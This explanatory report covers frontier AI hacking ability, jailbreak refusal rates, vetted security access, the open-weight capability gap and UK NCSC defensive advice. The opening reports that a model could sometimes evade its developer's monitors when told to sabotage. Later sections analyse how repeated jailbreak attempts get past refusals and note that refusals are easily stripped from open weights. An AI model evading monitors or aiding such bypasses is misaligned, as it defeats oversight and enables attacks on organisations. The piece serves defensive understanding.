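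OpenAI also monitors Astra for misalignment, meaning actions that the user didn't authorise. The monitoring covers every use of the model with tools, which would include an agent attacking a network. But when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues. This helps users stop an agent from doing things they didn't intend, but it does little to prevent deliberate misuse, because a dishonest user would presumably approve the action. In the interface for software developers, the task stops instead.

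Some of this monitoring relies on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that this kind of monitoring has become harder. GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions.

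OpenAI warned that the protections would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. It expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted.

### What a 91.5% refusal rate leaves open

A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse. On OpenAI's set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got past refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra could be higher or lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

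It is tempting to read 91.5% as the share of attackers whom OpenAI stops, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed is:

1 − 0.915^k

If each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is about 51%. The assumption of independence is unrealistic, though. The 8.5% may come from a few jailbreaks that nearly always work, in which case someone who knows one gets through immediately and everyone else keeps failing. Repeated failures may also lead OpenAI to treat the account as higher risk and apply the stricter limits.

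A long attack gives the model many opportunities to refuse. If an attacker needed to get ten separate requests past the model, each with an 8.5% chance, the overall chance would be about 1 in 50 billion. But if one successful jailbreak kept working for the rest of the session, the chance would still be 8.5%. OpenAI says that Astra also resists jailbreaks better than Sol over long sessions, but the 91.5% figure doesn't measure that difference.

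The figure also appears to cover only the model's refusals. If the classifiers caught nine in ten of the requests that the model failed to refuse, less than 1% would get through both. They would catch fewer if jailbreaks that get past the model also tend to get past the classifiers. Even if a request gets through, the model may still fail at the task.

OpenAI chose the requests in the test, and a new jailbreak may work better than any of them. Outside testers have found ways past the safeguards of earlier models. OpenAI retests each model against the jailbreaks it knows about and has a team that responds to new ones around the clock. Known jailbreaks therefore become less useful over time, but a determined attacker could still succeed with one that OpenAI hasn't found.

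### Vetted access through Daybreak

Strict safeguards also hinder the people who protect networks. They may need to find a flaw, or show that an attacker could exploit it, before they can fix it. Many of them faced high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak programme addresses this by giving approved security professionals access with fewer restrictions.

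Since August 2026, Daybreak has had two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, to most defenders. Daybreak Blue supports work such as reviewing code for flaws, analysing malicious software and checking that a security update works. Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained specially for security research, including research on exploiting flaws.

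Blue originally gave users GPT-5.6 Sol without the surrounding classifiers. But eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* notes that Sol could still refuse some requests, because its trained refusals remained. An OpenAI measure reported by The Next Web suggests how much these matter. It tracks how often a model completes requests for advanced attack work, such as combining several exploits:

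| Model and form of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers barely changed Sol's rate, so refusals were probably the main obstacle for the most dangerous requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is built on Sol, completed nearly all the requests. OpenAI trained it to refuse less and to perform better at this kind of work, and both changes could have raised its score.

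Sol completed only 1.5% of the advanced requests under standard safeguards, but it failed to refuse 41% of the requests in the jailbreak test. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different requests and one measured completion while the other measured refusal. Still, they suggest that a model can seem very safe when someone asks openly and much less safe when someone tries to get around its refusals.

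Daybreak Blue may offer more with Astra. OpenAI notes that the Astra results it published on 1 September reflect Blue access, not the standard product. Those results include the perfect score on ExploitBench, the test of exploiting known flaws, so a vetted defender could get some serious attack capability from Astra. OpenAI first gave this access to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to Blue later.

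According to Thesis9, OpenAI likewise reserves a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals for a small group of approved Daybreak users and continues to monitor what they do. Their version might be close to the one AISI tested, though AISI's may have had even fewer restrictions. Monitoring remains important because vetting can't guarantee that every approved user is honest or that nobody steals an approved account.

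### Models that anyone can download

All these protections depend on OpenAI running the model on computers it controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, and then can't monitor private copies, put filters around them or ban their users. Trained refusals remain in the published model, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often remove them easily.

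Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. If OpenAI discovers that GPT-6.2 Astra is more dangerous than it thought, it can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can stop offering downloads, but existing copies will still work and their owners can share them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* concludes that no lab can enforce a guardrail once people have the weights.

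Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can monitor their customers and block harmful use. OpenAI wants governments to require these companies and developers to secure the systems they control. But an attacker can choose a careless host or rent computers and run the model privately, so these measures will mainly stop people who do neither.

Open-weight models also have benefits. An organisation can run one without sending its data to an outside company, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it not to change. Researchers, including some at AISI, can study its inner workings. A defender with confidential records may reasonably prefer an open-weight model because nobody else sees what it is doing, and an attacker might prefer one for the same reason.

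The remaining safeguards haven't been much of an obstacle in tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's short hacking tasks, but AISI could still test it. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, helped with exploits and attacks without refusing when AISI and its American counterpart tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking at the time, though well behind the leading American models.

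### How far behind are they?

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. In its internal tests, the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI measures the gap by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well as the open-weight model and counting the months between their releases.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which test skills such as finding flaws in websites and working out how a program functions. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. The two models were similar at all four levels of difficulty, although only eight tasks were at the expert level. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

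The higher figure comes from The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 matched only Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

The method is also coarse, because it depends on which closed models are available for comparison. On The Last Ones, a closed model released between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might have matched GLM-5.2 more closely, which would have made the gap five or six months. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

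Seven months is probably the better estimate for an attack like the one on Zero Energy, because The Last Ones is the more similar test. But Zero Energy had no planted route, and solving it required original research. The gap could be larger for that kind of work, which neither of AISI's two comparisons measured.

Where open-weight models do match older closed ones, they are cheaper. The costs below use the developers' advertised prices, and the short tasks are ones that both models in the pair solved every time:

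| Type of test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Short task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Short task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

The short tasks give the fairer price comparison because both models succeeded at them, whereas a low-priced run on a range may simply have failed. An attacker could buy 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, but that would be little use if all 71 got stuck in the same place. The low prices will matter more once an open-weight model can finish a long attack, because its users could then afford to try it against many targets.

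### Why the NCSC expects this in 2027

*OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”，英国提醒企业：赶紧查漏洞！* (陈, 2026) reports that the NCSC, drawing on AISI's estimate, concluded that open-weight models are likely to have similar hacking abilities in 2027 and that people may bypass or remove their safeguards. 陈 gives the usual gap as four to six months, while AISI gives four to seven.

The choice between those ranges makes little difference. Adding the gap to the release dates of the two Astra models gives a rough forecast of when an open-weight model will match each of them:

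| Gap | Match for GPT-6 Astra | Match for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 7 months | April 2027 | June 2027 |
| 10 months, the longest AISI measured in 2025 | July 2027 | September 2027 |

Every date is in 2027. Open-weight models would take until 2028 to match GPT-6 Astra only if the gap grew to about 16 months, more than twice AISI's highest estimate for 2026. If the recent pattern continues, the NCSC's expectation will therefore probably hold, but a forecast of a particular month could easily be wrong.

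AISI has warned that the pattern may not continue. In July, it wrote that the gap it had measured was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring. It had measured the gap against models released by the end of February, before those jumps. The warning predates both Astra models but applies at least as strongly to them, since they went further.

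The gap could grow if the latest jump depended on computing power or training methods that developers of open-weight models can't easily get. It could shrink, as it did between 2025 and 2026, if those developers learn to get the same results more cheaply. Some developers might also decide not to publish the weights of a model that can break into a company's network.

Mythos Preview offers a way to check the 2027 forecast. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, so if the gap is four to seven months, an open-weight model should match it between August and November. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were still behind in July, but that was too early to show that the gap had grown. AISI could run the autumn's best open-weight models on The Last Ones. The forecast would be considerably more convincing if one of them matched Mythos Preview, while stalling at step 11, as GLM-5.2 did, would suggest that defenders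 have longer to prepare.

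## What does the result mean for real organisations?

On the day of AISI's announcement, the NCSC published a response by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Haigh called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their cyber risk. He thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks. He was particularly concerned about networks that don't meet Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding NCSC standard for organisations that run essential services.

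Haigh also cautioned that nobody should take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

### What the NCSC's judgement rests on

The judgement is based mainly on AISI's test. Both Astra models found and carried out a complex attack on a network that followed many best practices, and plenty of real companies have weaker networks. But those companies may have defenders, which Zero Energy lacked, and an attacker would first have to get into the network. The NCSC also handles real incidents and knows how British organisations run their systems, so Haigh was probably drawing on more than the test.

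"A proportion" is a modest claim, because there are so many networks. Suppose that a model had only a 1% chance of breaking into each of 1,000 badly maintained networks, and that the outcomes were independent. It would get into 10 of them on average, and the chance that it would get into at least one would be:

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

Haigh's judgement could therefore be right even if the models did far worse against real companies than they did in the test. It is much easier to defend if "a proportion" means one network in a hundred than if it means half. Haigh gave no figure, and the Zero Energy results can't be used to estimate one.

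The judgement is also about what the models could do, rather than what attackers can do now. An attacker would need an equally capable model without safeguards, and the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach this level in 2027.

Haigh added that such attacks would probably be detectable. Nobody was watching the network in AISI's test, so the test can't support this claim, but the NCSC's recent experience of real attacks does.

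### What attackers did with AI in 2026

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. Software makers then released fixes at a record rate. But Martin reported on 22 September that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

The position was similar on 3 November, when the NCSC launched its annual review. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts could see the surge in newly found flaws but no matching increase in their use by attackers.

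Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were using software designed for red teaming, in which an organisation pays people to find its weaknesses by attacking it. The software connects an AI model to hacking tools and lets the model work as an agent, much as AISI did in its test.

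The November statements are compatible, because AI-assisted attacks can increase sharply while the total barely changes. For example, if two in every 100 attacks in August used AI and that number then tripled, the total would rise only from 100 to 104. It wouldn't rise at all if the same criminals had switched to AI tools. The NCSC didn't publish a count, so the size of the rise is unknown.

The NCSC found that these agents worked faster than human attackers without such tools. They also searched more thoroughly, learned from their failures immediately and cost little to run on a large scale. However, none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the NCSC thought that best practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents also left plenty of traces for defenders to find, though the NCSC warned that this could change if developers of such software put more effort into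 stealth.

Most of these attackers were probably using much weaker models than GPT-6.2 Astra. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to free hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models. Safeguards can still limit what a reseller's customers do, but account checks are less useful if the developer doesn't know who is sending the requests.

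### The attack on the European Commission

Euronews connected the Zero Energy result with an attack on the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it on 19 November, after Politico had reported it. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the incident an "AI-generated cyber campaign" (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). It was the first time the EU had reported an attack that used an AI tool, according to Associated Press' *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

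The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than 10 days, affecting payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. The Commission caused some of the disruption by taking several services offline as a precaution. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. By 19 November, the Commission had restored most of the services, but the full extent of the damage was still unclear, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026).

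Regnier didn't name the tool, but Politico reported that the EU institutions' cyber security service had identified it as ARTEX, a free program released in July that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit weaknesses. Nobody has publicly linked the attack to either Astra model.

The Commission has not said whether the attackers could have got in without AI. It had already disclosed two other breaches in 2026, one in January and one in March, so a third breach doesn't by itself show that the attackers needed it.

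A week before the Commission confirmed the attack, the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX against government agencies and dozens of critical sectors. In some of these intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes.

This means that an organisation with ordinary weaknesses could already lose control of important systems within an afternoon, before most attackers have a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. It doesn't mean that ARTEX is better at hacking than Astra, because the FBI was describing some of the quickest of many intrusions, and the victims' networks may have been much easier to break into than Zero Energy.

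### Why real attackers use old weaknesses

In Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, while the AI agents in the NCSC's cases exploited familiar mistakes. The methods differed mostly because the targets did. Zero Energy had no planted attack route, so the models had little choice but to experiment. Real attackers can usually look for an organisation that has left a known weakness unfixed.

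The cost of an average break-in shows why they would do so:

cost per break-in = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A crude attack that nearly always fails can still cost less per break-in than one that always succeeds. As a made-up example, suppose that checking a company for well-known weaknesses costs $1 and leads to a break-in at one company in 50. The attacker then pays $50 per break-in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on Zero Energy, at a median cost of $168.

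Unlike a criminal gang seeking ransoms, a spy who wants a particular laboratory's secrets can't move on to another victim. If the laboratory has fixed the familiar weaknesses, the spy has good reason to pay for an attack that involves research. The fictional company in Zero Energy is a target of this kind. The test result is therefore especially relevant to organisations with valuable secrets, whereas the attacks the NCSC saw in the autumn could affect almost anyone.

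The NCSC's evidence may also understate how often attackers use new methods, because it covers only the attacks that somebody noticed. A noisy agent that exploits a well-known flaw is easier to notice than a quiet one that uses a zero-day. Still, the NCSC had reports from organisations in several sectors, so familiar weaknesses are clearly a large part of the problem.

AI also makes old weaknesses more dangerous, because many organisations were unknowingly relying on attackers not having time to find them. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key, a piece of secret text that lets one program log in to another. In the past, such a key might have gone unnoticed for years because no attacker had the patience to look for it, but an AI agent can find it in minutes.

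The NCSC expects these trends to continue. Its assessment *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* covers threats up to 2028 and draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. British intelligence analysts normally use "highly likely" for a probability of about 80–90%.

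*Cyber chief*, a November news release from the NCSC, gives a more specific forecast, warning of AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years. Zero Energy supports this forecast only indirectly, because it imitates an office network. An attack on a power station or a water company might also require knowledge of industrial equipment.

### What the NCSC advises

Haigh's advice starts with risk assessments. He considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier to be probably out of date. Organisations can't fix every weakness, so they accept some because an attack seems too unlikely to justify the expense. A common way to decide is to estimate the average loss per year:

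expected yearly loss = chance of an attack in a year × damage from the attack

Suppose a company's old system has a weakness with a 1% chance of leading to an attack in a given year, and the attack would cost £500,000. The expected loss is £5,000 a year, so the company may reasonably decide against spending £20,000 a year to prevent it. If cheap AI agents raise the chance to 10% by making more attackers able and willing to exploit the weakness, the expected loss rises to £50,000 a year. The £20,000 would then be worth spending, even though the system and the possible damage haven't changed.

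AISI's experiment with the multi-user computing system showed that an organisation which has accepted five small risks may also need to consider their combined effect.

#### Disconnecting what need not be online

The NCSC's first priority for technical teams is the internet-connected "edge", the systems that outsiders can reach. It wants organisations to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be online. A remote attacker can't send commands to a system with no connection, however capable the attacker's AI model is.

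For the systems that stay online, Haigh asks whether the organisation knows what they are, maintains them quickly enough, and could detect suspicious activity, isolate them and recover them. KBY Technologies suggests starting with a list of every service reachable from the internet and a named person responsible for each. Such a list makes it less likely that a server is forgotten and left without updates.

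The NCSC also suggests moving many systems behind a corporate VPN or an identity management service, so that people have to prove who they are before they can reach them. An attacker then faces one well-protected entry point instead of dozens of neglected ones. That entry point still has to be kept secure, because a flaw in the VPN could let the attacker through.

Because of the configuration error, Zero Energy can't show how well such measures would have worked. But the Astra models, starting from inside, reached the research network in every run they finished, which is a good reason to keep attackers out of internal systems in the first place.

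#### Fixing flaws within hours

Haigh wants organisations to fix flaws in their internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", because attackers can compare the software before and after a fix, work out what was wrong, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. New Zealand's NCSC warns in *Frontier AI* that organisations have less time to act because AI lets attackers use flaws sooner after they are discovered.

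Suppose attackers need a day after the release of a fix to turn the flaw into an attack. A company that installs the fix in 12 hours is protected before the attack is ready, while a company that takes three days is vulnerable for two. If AI cuts the attackers' time to six hours, the fast company is vulnerable for six hours and the slow one for 66.

Installing fixes faster doesn't protect against a zero-day, because no fix exists yet. New Zealand's agency therefore advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in, and to add layers of defence and monitoring inside the network. The British NCSC also recommends continuous monitoring for signs of a break-in.

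#### Retiring unsupported systems

When a manufacturer stops supporting a product, it stops releasing fixes for new flaws, but AI models can keep finding them. Haigh therefore advises organisations to replace or remove any internet-facing system that they can't scan, update or monitor. Until they do, they should assume that an attacker may already be inside it.

This will probably be the most expensive part of the advice. A hospital or factory may depend on an old program that runs only on an old computer, and replacing both could take years. The NCSC blames much of the problem on "tech on the cheap", as organisations saved money for years by putting off such replacements. If an organisation can't replace a system soon, taking it offline at least makes it much harder for attackers to reach.

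#### Logins, backups and rehearsals

For the rest of the network, the NCSC recommends passkeys, which replace a password with a secret stored on the user's device. Where passkeys aren't available, it recommends a second proof of identity besides the password, especially for administrators and people who log in remotely. In the summer of 2026, several AI developers' models accidentally reached real systems during security tests. Martin reports that in most of those cases the models got in by basic means, including reusing exposed logins. Passkeys remove the passwords that this kind of attack depends on.

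The NCSC also wants organisations to test their backups and rehearse their response to an attack. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may be incomplete. Rehearsals help because there may be very little time to act. Even the 15.4 hours of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run would be enough only if somebody noticed the attack and had the authority to disconnect the affected computers. A company would lose most of that time if it spent the first night finding out who can approve a shutdown.

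#### What is new in the advice

Haigh acknowledges that none of this advice is new, but organisations now need to follow it sooner. In an open letter earlier in 2026, the UK government similarly asked business leaders to plan for a rapid increase in AI capabilities over the next year.

The NCSC's familiar advice is still relevant after Zero Energy, because the network hadn't followed all of it. It used many best practices, but its security updates were out of date and nobody was monitoring it. The result is a warning against relying only on a well-designed network. It doesn't show that the models would have succeeded if somebody had installed the updates and watched for intruders.

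### Who can use AI more freely?

The British authorities agree that AI can help defenders as well as attackers, but they differ in emphasis about who will gain more. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers have the advantage for now because they can give AI more freedom to act on its own.

His argument, as Martin describes it, is that AI agents are good at tasks with clear feedback, and attackers get clear feedback because an exploit either works or doesn't. Defenders often don't. If a company changes a setting and no attack follows, the change may have stopped one, or there may have been no attack to stop.

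The other part is that an attacker loses very little when an attack fails, while a defender works on systems that people are using. An AI agent that installs a faulty update or blocks the wrong connection could shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between this and a real attack, "except that the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". A human therefore has to consider each risky action and take responsibility for it, which slows the defence down.

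The Commission's experience shows that defensive action can be disruptive even when people are in charge, since it had to take its own services offline. That may well have been the right decision, but an AI agent that did the same after a false alarm would have caused similar, unnecessary disruption.

Chismon recommends that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising information about threats for human analysts. The NCSC also offers a framework for judging whether a task is safe to automate, based on how much of the organisation the action could affect, how serious and predictable the effects would be, and whether somebody could reverse them.

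By this standard, AI is well suited to searching an organisation's own software for flaws. The search can run on a copy of the code, so a mistake doesn't interrupt anybody's work. People can also check whether a suspected flaw is real, which gives a fairly clear measure of success. Chismon's argument applies much less to this kind of defence.

### The government's trials

*When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), published by the NCSC and AISI's parent department, DSIT, describes weekly hackathons in which teams from nine British government organisations used AI models to search their own public code for flaws. Specialists from AISI and the NCSC helped them.

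The organisers gave the teams access to the models but let them choose their own methods. One team passed each codebase through six AI agents, each checking and challenging the previous one's work. One agent downgraded a suspected flaw after finding a backup mechanism already in place. A team member then checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. Another team first ran ordinary scanning programs, then had AI models investigate the results, partly to see whether several small weaknesses could be combined into an attack.

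The teams made 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have let an attacker skip a login, read private data or run code on a government server. They fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anybody had exploited any of the 407.

The models' tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. This is very cheap, but it leaves out the time of the people who ran the models and checked their work. Some of the 407 findings were weaknesses that the organisations already knew about and had protections against, so each new, serious flaw must have cost more than £32.

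The trials are good evidence that defenders can use AI to find real flaws and fix the worst of them. They don't contradict Chismon, though, because people checked the results and decided what to do. The conditions were also favourable, because the government owned the code and could change it, whereas a company that buys its software has to wait for the supplier to release a fix. The code was also public, so an attacker could have run the same search.

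Other officials are more optimistic than Chismon about this kind of work. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* quotes Chichester, an NCSC official, as saying that the government was finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that Horne thinks AI's effect on finding flaws could be positive in the longer term, provided that suppliers use it on their own products.

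### Finding flaws and fixing them

Horne's condition matters because finding a flaw doesn't by itself make anyone safer. The supplier has to write a fix, and then every customer has to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but customers still have to test updates, schedule restarts and deal with anything that breaks.

The number of fixes is already very large. Horne said in November that major suppliers were releasing hundreds in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws the month before. (The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on a large share of the world's servers.) The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* told organisations to get ready for a flood of fixes for problems that had built up over decades.

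If suppliers release r fixes a month and a company can install only s of them, its backlog after m months is:

(r − s) × m

A company that installs 100 fixes a month while suppliers release 150 will be 600 behind after a year. If AI doubles the number of releases to 300, the company will be 2,400 behind, four times as many. Real companies can do better because a single update often contains many fixes and some software updates itself. They can also install the most urgent fixes first, as the government teams did with their critical findings.

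Even so, attackers are likely to gain more at first from a burst of discoveries, as Chismon expects. Each fix gives them a clue to a flaw they might never have found, and some companies will be slow to install it. Defenders may gain more later, as Horne hopes, because the software is safer once most companies have installed the fixes. The length of the dangerous period depends mainly on how quickly organisations can install fixes, and for an unsupported system it may never end.

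The NCSC hopes to shorten this period with Cyber Shield, a planned system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Fixing the weaknesses is harder than finding them. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* lists automated fixing among the challenges the NCSC still wants to work on. In ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, Kevin Marriott of the security training company Immersive asks how the government plans to deal with everything the models find.

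Chismon, whose agency is building Cyber Shield, warned organisations not to wait for AI to defend them. He expects dependable automated defence to take time and research, and advises organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way" until then.
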